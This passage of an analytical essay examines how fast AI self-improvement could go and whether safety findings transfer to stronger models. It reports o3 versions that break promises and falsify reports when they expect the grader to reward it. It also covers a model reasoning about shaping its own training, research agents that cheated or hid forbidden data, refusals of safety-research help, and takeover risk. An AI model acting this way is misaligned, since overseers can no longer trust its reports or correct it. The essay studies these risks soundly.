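When *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work but AI works twice as fast, so each doubling takes as long as the last. When *r* is 0.7, the work grows 2.69-fold, so each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. When *r* is 2, the work grows only 1.41-fold, so each doubling takes 0.71 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

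| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Third doubling | 10.9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Fourth doubling | 14.6 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| Total | 39.6 months | 24 months | 15.4 months |

If *r* stayed at 2, software quality would become infinite after about 20 months. That can't happen, so *r* would have to fall or something else would have to slow progress, but the model includes no such limit. It also treats software quality as a single number, although an AI system can be excellent at writing code and poor at choosing what to study. It starts from complete automation, so it doesn't describe the years when people and AI share the work. It also assumes that research speed depends only on software, with no delay for experiments or training.

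### What anyone knows about r

Economists can estimate *r* from fields that have records of both improvements and the effort behind them. In 2024, Ege Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI estimated it at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program, and above 1 for computer vision, though with wide uncertainty. Eth and Davidson concluded that improvements in AI software could well outpace the diminishing returns. Davidson and Tom Houlden later used a range for *r* of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimated about a 60% chance that the feedback loop would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

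The range from 0.4 to 3.6 includes both a rapid slowdown and an explosion, so these probabilities depend heavily on judgement. Most of the data also come from years in which companies were buying many more chips. If some of the progress came from having more chips for experiments, attributing all of it to researchers makes the estimate of *r* too high.

More recently, METR's assessment of Anthropic found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. He writes that a single jump with Claude Mythos, at an otherwise unchanged pace, could explain the progress of public models, but not the progress seen once Anthropic's internal models are included. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks,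 and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A doubling in speed also doesn't show that *r* is above 1. Research speeds up whenever a company hands another part of it to AI, even if *r* is low. Once AI does all of the research, any further acceleration has to come from the feedback loop. The assessment is therefore better evidence that automation is well under way than of what will happen afterward.

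### Experiments, chips and training time

To find out whether most ideas work, AI researchers have to train models and measure the results, which takes chips and time. AI may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but it can't make the experiment finish much sooner.

For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, but it suggests that a better model can make a skilled researcher substantially faster.

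Suppose half of a research project is work of that kind and the other half is waiting for experiments. Making the first half 1.8 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.29 times as fast. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. A company could avoid some of the waiting by running smaller experiments or choosing them more carefully, which a good AI researcher might do well.

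How far research labour can replace computing power is largely an empirical question, and the answer so far depends on the method. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, research labour could easily substitute for computing power. In another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the best models, the two were complements, so extra labour achieved little without extra computing power.

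A small change to Eth and Davidson's model shows why a computing bottleneck matters. If computing power holds back research, software that is twice as good may make research only 2^p times as fast, where *p* is less than 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − p) times as long as the last. With Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 1.2 for *r*, that is 0.89 times as long if there is no bottleneck (*p* = 1). If *p* is 0.5, it is 1.26 times as long, and progress slows down.

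Training time may set a limit too. In the example where *r* is 2, the fourth doubling takes 2.1 months. If developers needed a new three-month training run for each doubling, the fourth would take at least three months. They could use shorter runs, but halving the length of a run on the same chips also halves the computation that goes into the model, so they would need software twice as efficient to train an equally capable model. Eth and Davidson discuss both experiments and training time, and think there may be ways around these limits, such as improving a model after its main training.

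### Christiano's year and Erdil's 2040

Paul Christiano, whose 2018 definition of slow takeoff required several years of unusual growth, now thinks there may be very little time. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he spoke as a private citizen in the Dwarkesh Patel interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at closer to 10% than to 1%, and at "significantly more" than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his position as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as possible.

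World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so if superintelligence arrived next year and soon doubled output within a single year, that would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

Christiano worries that companies couldn't slow down even if they saw their models going wrong, because their security is too weak. Someone could steal the models, or the methods for building them, and carry on. He would pause improvements in AI methods until companies can protect them. He also doubts that any single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI systems will find a better one during the acceleration. Much of the safety research would then have to happen when there was least time to check it.

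Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects much slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says he disagrees with Christiano mainly about the feedback loop in software. In this scenario, AI improves itself by using a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data more and more efficiently, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil sees only a 10% to 20% chance of this within three years, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher estimate. His median date for the automation of all work is 2040.

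Erdil explained some of his doubts in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. Research effort and computing power have grown together, so we can't tell from the record what effort alone would achieve. If effort alone would achieve little, progress will depend on how quickly companies can build chip factories and power stations. This lack of evidence is a good reason not to assume an explosion, but it also makes one hard to rule out.

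Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil, puts the chance of an explosion above 50%. He thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He also thinks AI's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something, would then disappear fairly quickly. In an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating it by the end of that year.

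These forecasts are closer than they look. Patel expected a debate but found that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on much more than he had thought, including that the world has no adequate plan. Erdil's lowest estimate is still a one-in-ten chance that, within three years, there will be a change most institutions could not keep up with. But the difference between the forecasts still affects what to do now, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

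### How past forecasts have done

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd also underestimated progress, despite expecting faster progress than most. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

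Some later forecasts were also too low. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Patel had argued for a year and a half that models are less useful than they seem because they lack basic learning abilities. He still thinks so, but *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) explains why he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

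Cotra's January forecast did better than she later expected. She predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours, although on different tasks, so she may have overcorrected in March.

Todd's results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI progress will soon slow down without a clear cause. They are much weaker evidence on whether Christiano or Erdil is right, because they cover only eighteen months, when companies were spending heavily on chips and people still directed the research. Forecasters could have underestimated progress on every benchmark in that period and still be right that *r* is below 1.

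### The window in each case, and how to tell which it is

Suppose AI takes over all AI research, the first doubling of software quality takes six months, and usable evidence of a danger appears two doublings before the danger does. If the evidence appears at the start of the third doubling, people have about 25 months to respond when *r* is 0.7, 12 months when *r* is 1, and five months when *r* is 2.

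The gap widens after that. When *r* is 2, the seventh and eighth doublings together take about 39 days, compared with the earlier window of about five months. They would happen about a year and a half after AI took over the research. When *r* is 0.7, the same two doublings would take about seven years. A computing bottleneck would make the fast case more like the slow one, but until it took effect, people would still have to respond quickly.

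Even if AI follows Erdil's slower course, some dangers may still arrive soon. At the newer pace, models will take about seven months to gain an ability that is two doublings of the time horizon away, even without an explosion. Institutions might have until 2040 to prepare for the automation of all work, but much less time to prepare for a new kind of cyberattack.

The time horizon is a poor way to tell the cases apart. It rises both when software improves and when companies buy more chips, and a factor-of-two error in one model's horizon is as large as a doubling. A better measure is how much computing power a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If each halving of that amount takes less time than the last, while the chips available for research stay the same, the feedback loop is getting stronger. If the halvings take longer, diminishing returns or bottlenecks outweigh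 the feedback.

OpenAI's record of its models' perplexity could supply part of this. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company proposed it as a measure for pacing. Measuring perplexity doesn't require timing people, and models can't run out of hard tasks in the same way. But perplexity mainly measures the first stage of training, so it could miss improvements from later stages, and companies would have to test their models on the same text to compare them.

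Even with a good measure, it takes months to see whether progress is speeding up. In the fast case, the second doubling takes 4.2 months instead of six and ends about ten months after AI takes over the research. The next two doublings together take only five months. Developers could find out sooner by measuring smaller improvements every month, or by testing the bottleneck before AI does all the research. For example, a company could give several teams the same number of chips but different amounts of AI labour, and compare how much they achieve. Only the companies can run that test at the frontier, and outsiders will learn the result only if the companies publish it.

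## Whether lessons from today's models hold for stronger ones

Even if AI progress is slow, the extra time helps only if what people learn still applies to later models. Suppose a developer studies its models for two years, but three quarters of its findings stop applying before a dangerous model arrives. It ends up with as much useful knowledge as it would have gained in six months if every finding had lasted. Losses also compound. If 80% of findings remain valid with each new generation of models, only 41% are still valid after four generations.

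Whether safety findings transfer to more capable models is a separate question from whether AI can speed up safety research enough to keep pace with capabilities research. If findings transfer badly, researchers have to redo much of their work for each generation of models, so their speed matters more. Findings could transfer badly even if capabilities grow fairly smoothly, as Google DeepMind assumes, because a model's aims could still change abruptly.

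### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developer wants, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, but they differ when the grader makes mistakes or nobody is grading. Both situations are more likely once AI does work that people can't easily check.

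*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers then changed what each version believed about its grader.

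To do this, they trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents, in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. None of the documents described how an AI had behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. The difference between the copies measures reward-seeking:

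gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when leadership prefers them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers repeated this for three harmless features of coding style. They set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, users and an invented EU law, and those three against one another. They trained 36 copies of each version of o3 and ran them on 14 coding tests.

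On average, later versions sided with the grader more, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more sensitive to everyone's wishes.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can complete its task only by breaking the promise. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership always preferred the opposite of what the grader preferred.

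| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Training reduced the rate of broken promises from 24% to 9% when the test obviously rewarded honesty, but more than doubled it when the model expected a reward for finishing the task. A developer who compared the two versions only in the first case would think that training had made the model more honest, and would not expect it to break more promises in the second. Another test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

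### How much one training run can show

These results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Reward-seeking clearly increased on two of the four main coding tests, and the evidence on the other two was mixed. The versions also had no safety training, so the 87% is weak evidence of how often a released model would break a promise.

The researchers also checked their method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the method usually identified whom each model was trained to please. But on three of four tests, it suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The method worked better on two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on coding tests. That training raised the average gap on one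 feature of coding style from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The method may not work on stronger models, which might recognize a belief as implanted and hide how they would really behave.

In December, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Perhaps something particular to OpenAI's training made o3 reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues, who had needed many attempts to get their own documents right, had warned that failing to find the effect in a new model could also mean that the documents had not worked. The failed replication is a good reason to doubt that reinforcement learning usually has this effect, but a weaker reason to doubt the finding about o3.

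Newer models show related signs. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed that this open-weight model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions might affect its later training. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting aims it thought its developers shared. A misaligned model could use the same reasoning to preserve its own aims by behaving well during training.

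Apollo Research now gives tests of current models second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" (*Apollo Update May 2026*). It would rather find out how changes in training affect a model's aims.

### Why varied training may encourage reward-seeking

The most developed attempt so far is *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

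As a simplified example, suppose a company can afford 1,000 rounds of training, split evenly across its tasks. With ten tasks, a trick that works on only one of them can be reinforced 100 times. With 1,000 tasks, it can be reinforced only once. But working out what the grader rewards helps with every task, so that habit can be reinforced 1,000 times in either case.

In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety can also make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes.

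Traits that nobody meant to reward can spread too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with an equation from evolutionary biology:

change in the average trait = covariance of reinforcement and the trait

Suppose one training step makes half of a model's answers 20% more likely and the other half 20% less likely. If 60% of the favoured answers happen to be flattering, compared with 40% of the others, the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 52%. Over many steps the effect can become large, even if flattery was never a grading criterion.

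The prediction about variety is awkward for developers because varied training is a standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson. Developers usually hope that only a model with the intended aim will succeed in every situation. But a model that correctly guesses what each grader will reward will also succeed in all of them, so training doesn't favour one over the other.

A theory that correctly predicted the traits of the next few models would be a better reason for trust than a good record on past ones. But it would still have been tested only on models too weak to cause an irreversible catastrophe, so it would not fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that people get only one chance.

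### Safety methods that kept working

In June 2026 OpenAI reported that using a small amount of reinforcement learning to encourage good behaviour had wide effects. It trained a model on realistic conversations about subjects like health and law, rewarding traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On over 80% of more than 50 separate benchmarks, the model did better than one trained with the same computing power but without these conversations.

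Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect newer models have less room to improve and would need better training data than the study used. If they are right about the data, the method may keep working as models become more capable, but developers will have to keep improving the data.

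There is also direct evidence that methods transfer to larger models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes training methods that AI agents developed on models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The methods for all ten kinds of misbehaviour studied kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a separate early test, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, that version came close to the released model's scores on the same ten problems.

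The test with Opus 4.8 is especially encouraging, since weaker AI helped to correct a stronger model. But most of the evidence concerns small models, and a 4.7-fold increase in size is a much smaller change than going from today's models to superhuman ones. Better test results also can't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that had become better at pleasing graders would score better too. Chen and colleagues guarded against some of this with hidden benchmarks and open-ended conversations, but a model could still recognise those as tests.

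Safety methods can therefore keep working on models that are at least modestly larger, when they target problems that people know how to measure. To find out how long a method lasts, a developer could choose one now, publish a prediction of how well it will work on the next three or four generations of models, and apply it to each without changes. If the method declined gradually, the developer would have time to prepare a replacement. A sudden failure after several successes would support the view that today's lessons will stop applying abruptly.

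Companies could test the claim about variety more directly by training several copies of a model with the same computing power but different numbers of tasks, then measuring reward-seeking in each. Repeating this at two or three companies would show whether the o3 result was unusual. Researchers could also plant a hidden aim in a strong model and check whether methods developed on weaker models find it, though a planted aim may be easier to detect than one that arises by itself.

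### AI agents as safety researchers

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how well AI agents can do safety research. For each problem, such as deception or flattery, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

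Each score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method got zero unless it improved all of them. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten problems, the agents' best method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 people who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour to pay a human researcher.

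The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the people could not see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that agents don't need people to tell them where to start on problems like these.

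The agents also cheated in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and others hid that they had used forbidden data. The researchers caught and excluded these runs, but a company with weaker checks might have counted them as progress.

People had already done an important part of the work by choosing the problems and building the benchmarks. No benchmark can directly score answers to some of the hardest questions in AI safety, such as whether a method will work on a model that doesn't exist yet.

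### Judging which research is worth doing

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

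Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%, and guessing would get 50%. The margin of error for each model is about ten points, so even the best score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at general agent tasks but scored near chance here, so being better at other tasks had not clearly made models better at this one.

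The test measures agreement with experts, who may themselves be wrong. Before the discussions, two researchers choosing independently agreed only about 53% of the time. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it. That may be fairly easy to correct.

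AI shows a similar weakness in other research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 research proposals, written by six models from the literature up to 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. The models often chose topics and methods similar to those in the papers, but rarely the concrete approaches people later used. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on expected success. Poor judgement may therefore slow capability research too, which would narrow the gap between the two kinds of research.

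Mistakes in capability research are easier to notice than mistakes in safety research, because a bad idea usually produces a model that scores no better. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that safety research by AI could look convincing while containing errors that both people and AI miss, even if the AI doing the research had no wish to deceive anyone. A developer would then wrongly believe that its next model was safe.

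Deliberate sabotage is a further worry. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants for safety research and found no confirmed sabotage, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help. A refusal wastes time, but the researcher can see it. The models tested are much weaker than today's.

### If capabilities speed up more than safety

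Suppose that without AI's help, developers would need ten years to build a dangerous model, and safety researchers would need five to learn how to make it safe. The safety work would finish five years early. Now suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast:

capability research: 10 years ÷ 10 = 12 months

safety research: 5 years ÷ 3 = 20 months

The safety work now finishes eight months late, even though AI has made it three times as fast. At these speeds, the safety work finishes in time only if it takes less than 30% as much work as building the dangerous model.

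A slowdown could make up the difference in this example. If capability research went six times as fast instead of ten, it would take 20 months, the same as safety research. Safety researchers could also close the gap by doing two of their five years' work before the speed-up begins. But if half their findings didn't transfer and they had to do ten years' work instead of five, they would need 40 months and finish 28 months late, which even a two-year slowdown wouldn't make up.

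The gap between threefold and tenfold could arise even if AI were good at most safety work. If AI did three quarters of the work ten times as fast and the remaining quarter took as long as before, safety research would go only about three times as fast overall. The slow quarter might be choosing what to study and checking whether the conclusions are right.

The actual speeds of safety and capability research are much less certain. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but Chen and colleagues' results can't be converted into a similar figure for safety research as a whole. A company could measure both by specifying a result for each of its safety and capability teams to work towards, then randomly giving some teams its newest model and the rest an older one. METR's pilot on a single research task used a similar design.

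Testing judgement takes longer, possibly a year or more, because researchers would have to carry out both proposals in each of many pairs and see which one produced more useful results. A company could study undetected errors more quickly by planting known mistakes in AI-written safety research and counting how many its human and AI reviewers find. If they found only half, the company would have good reason to check its existing safety research again before using it to train the next model.
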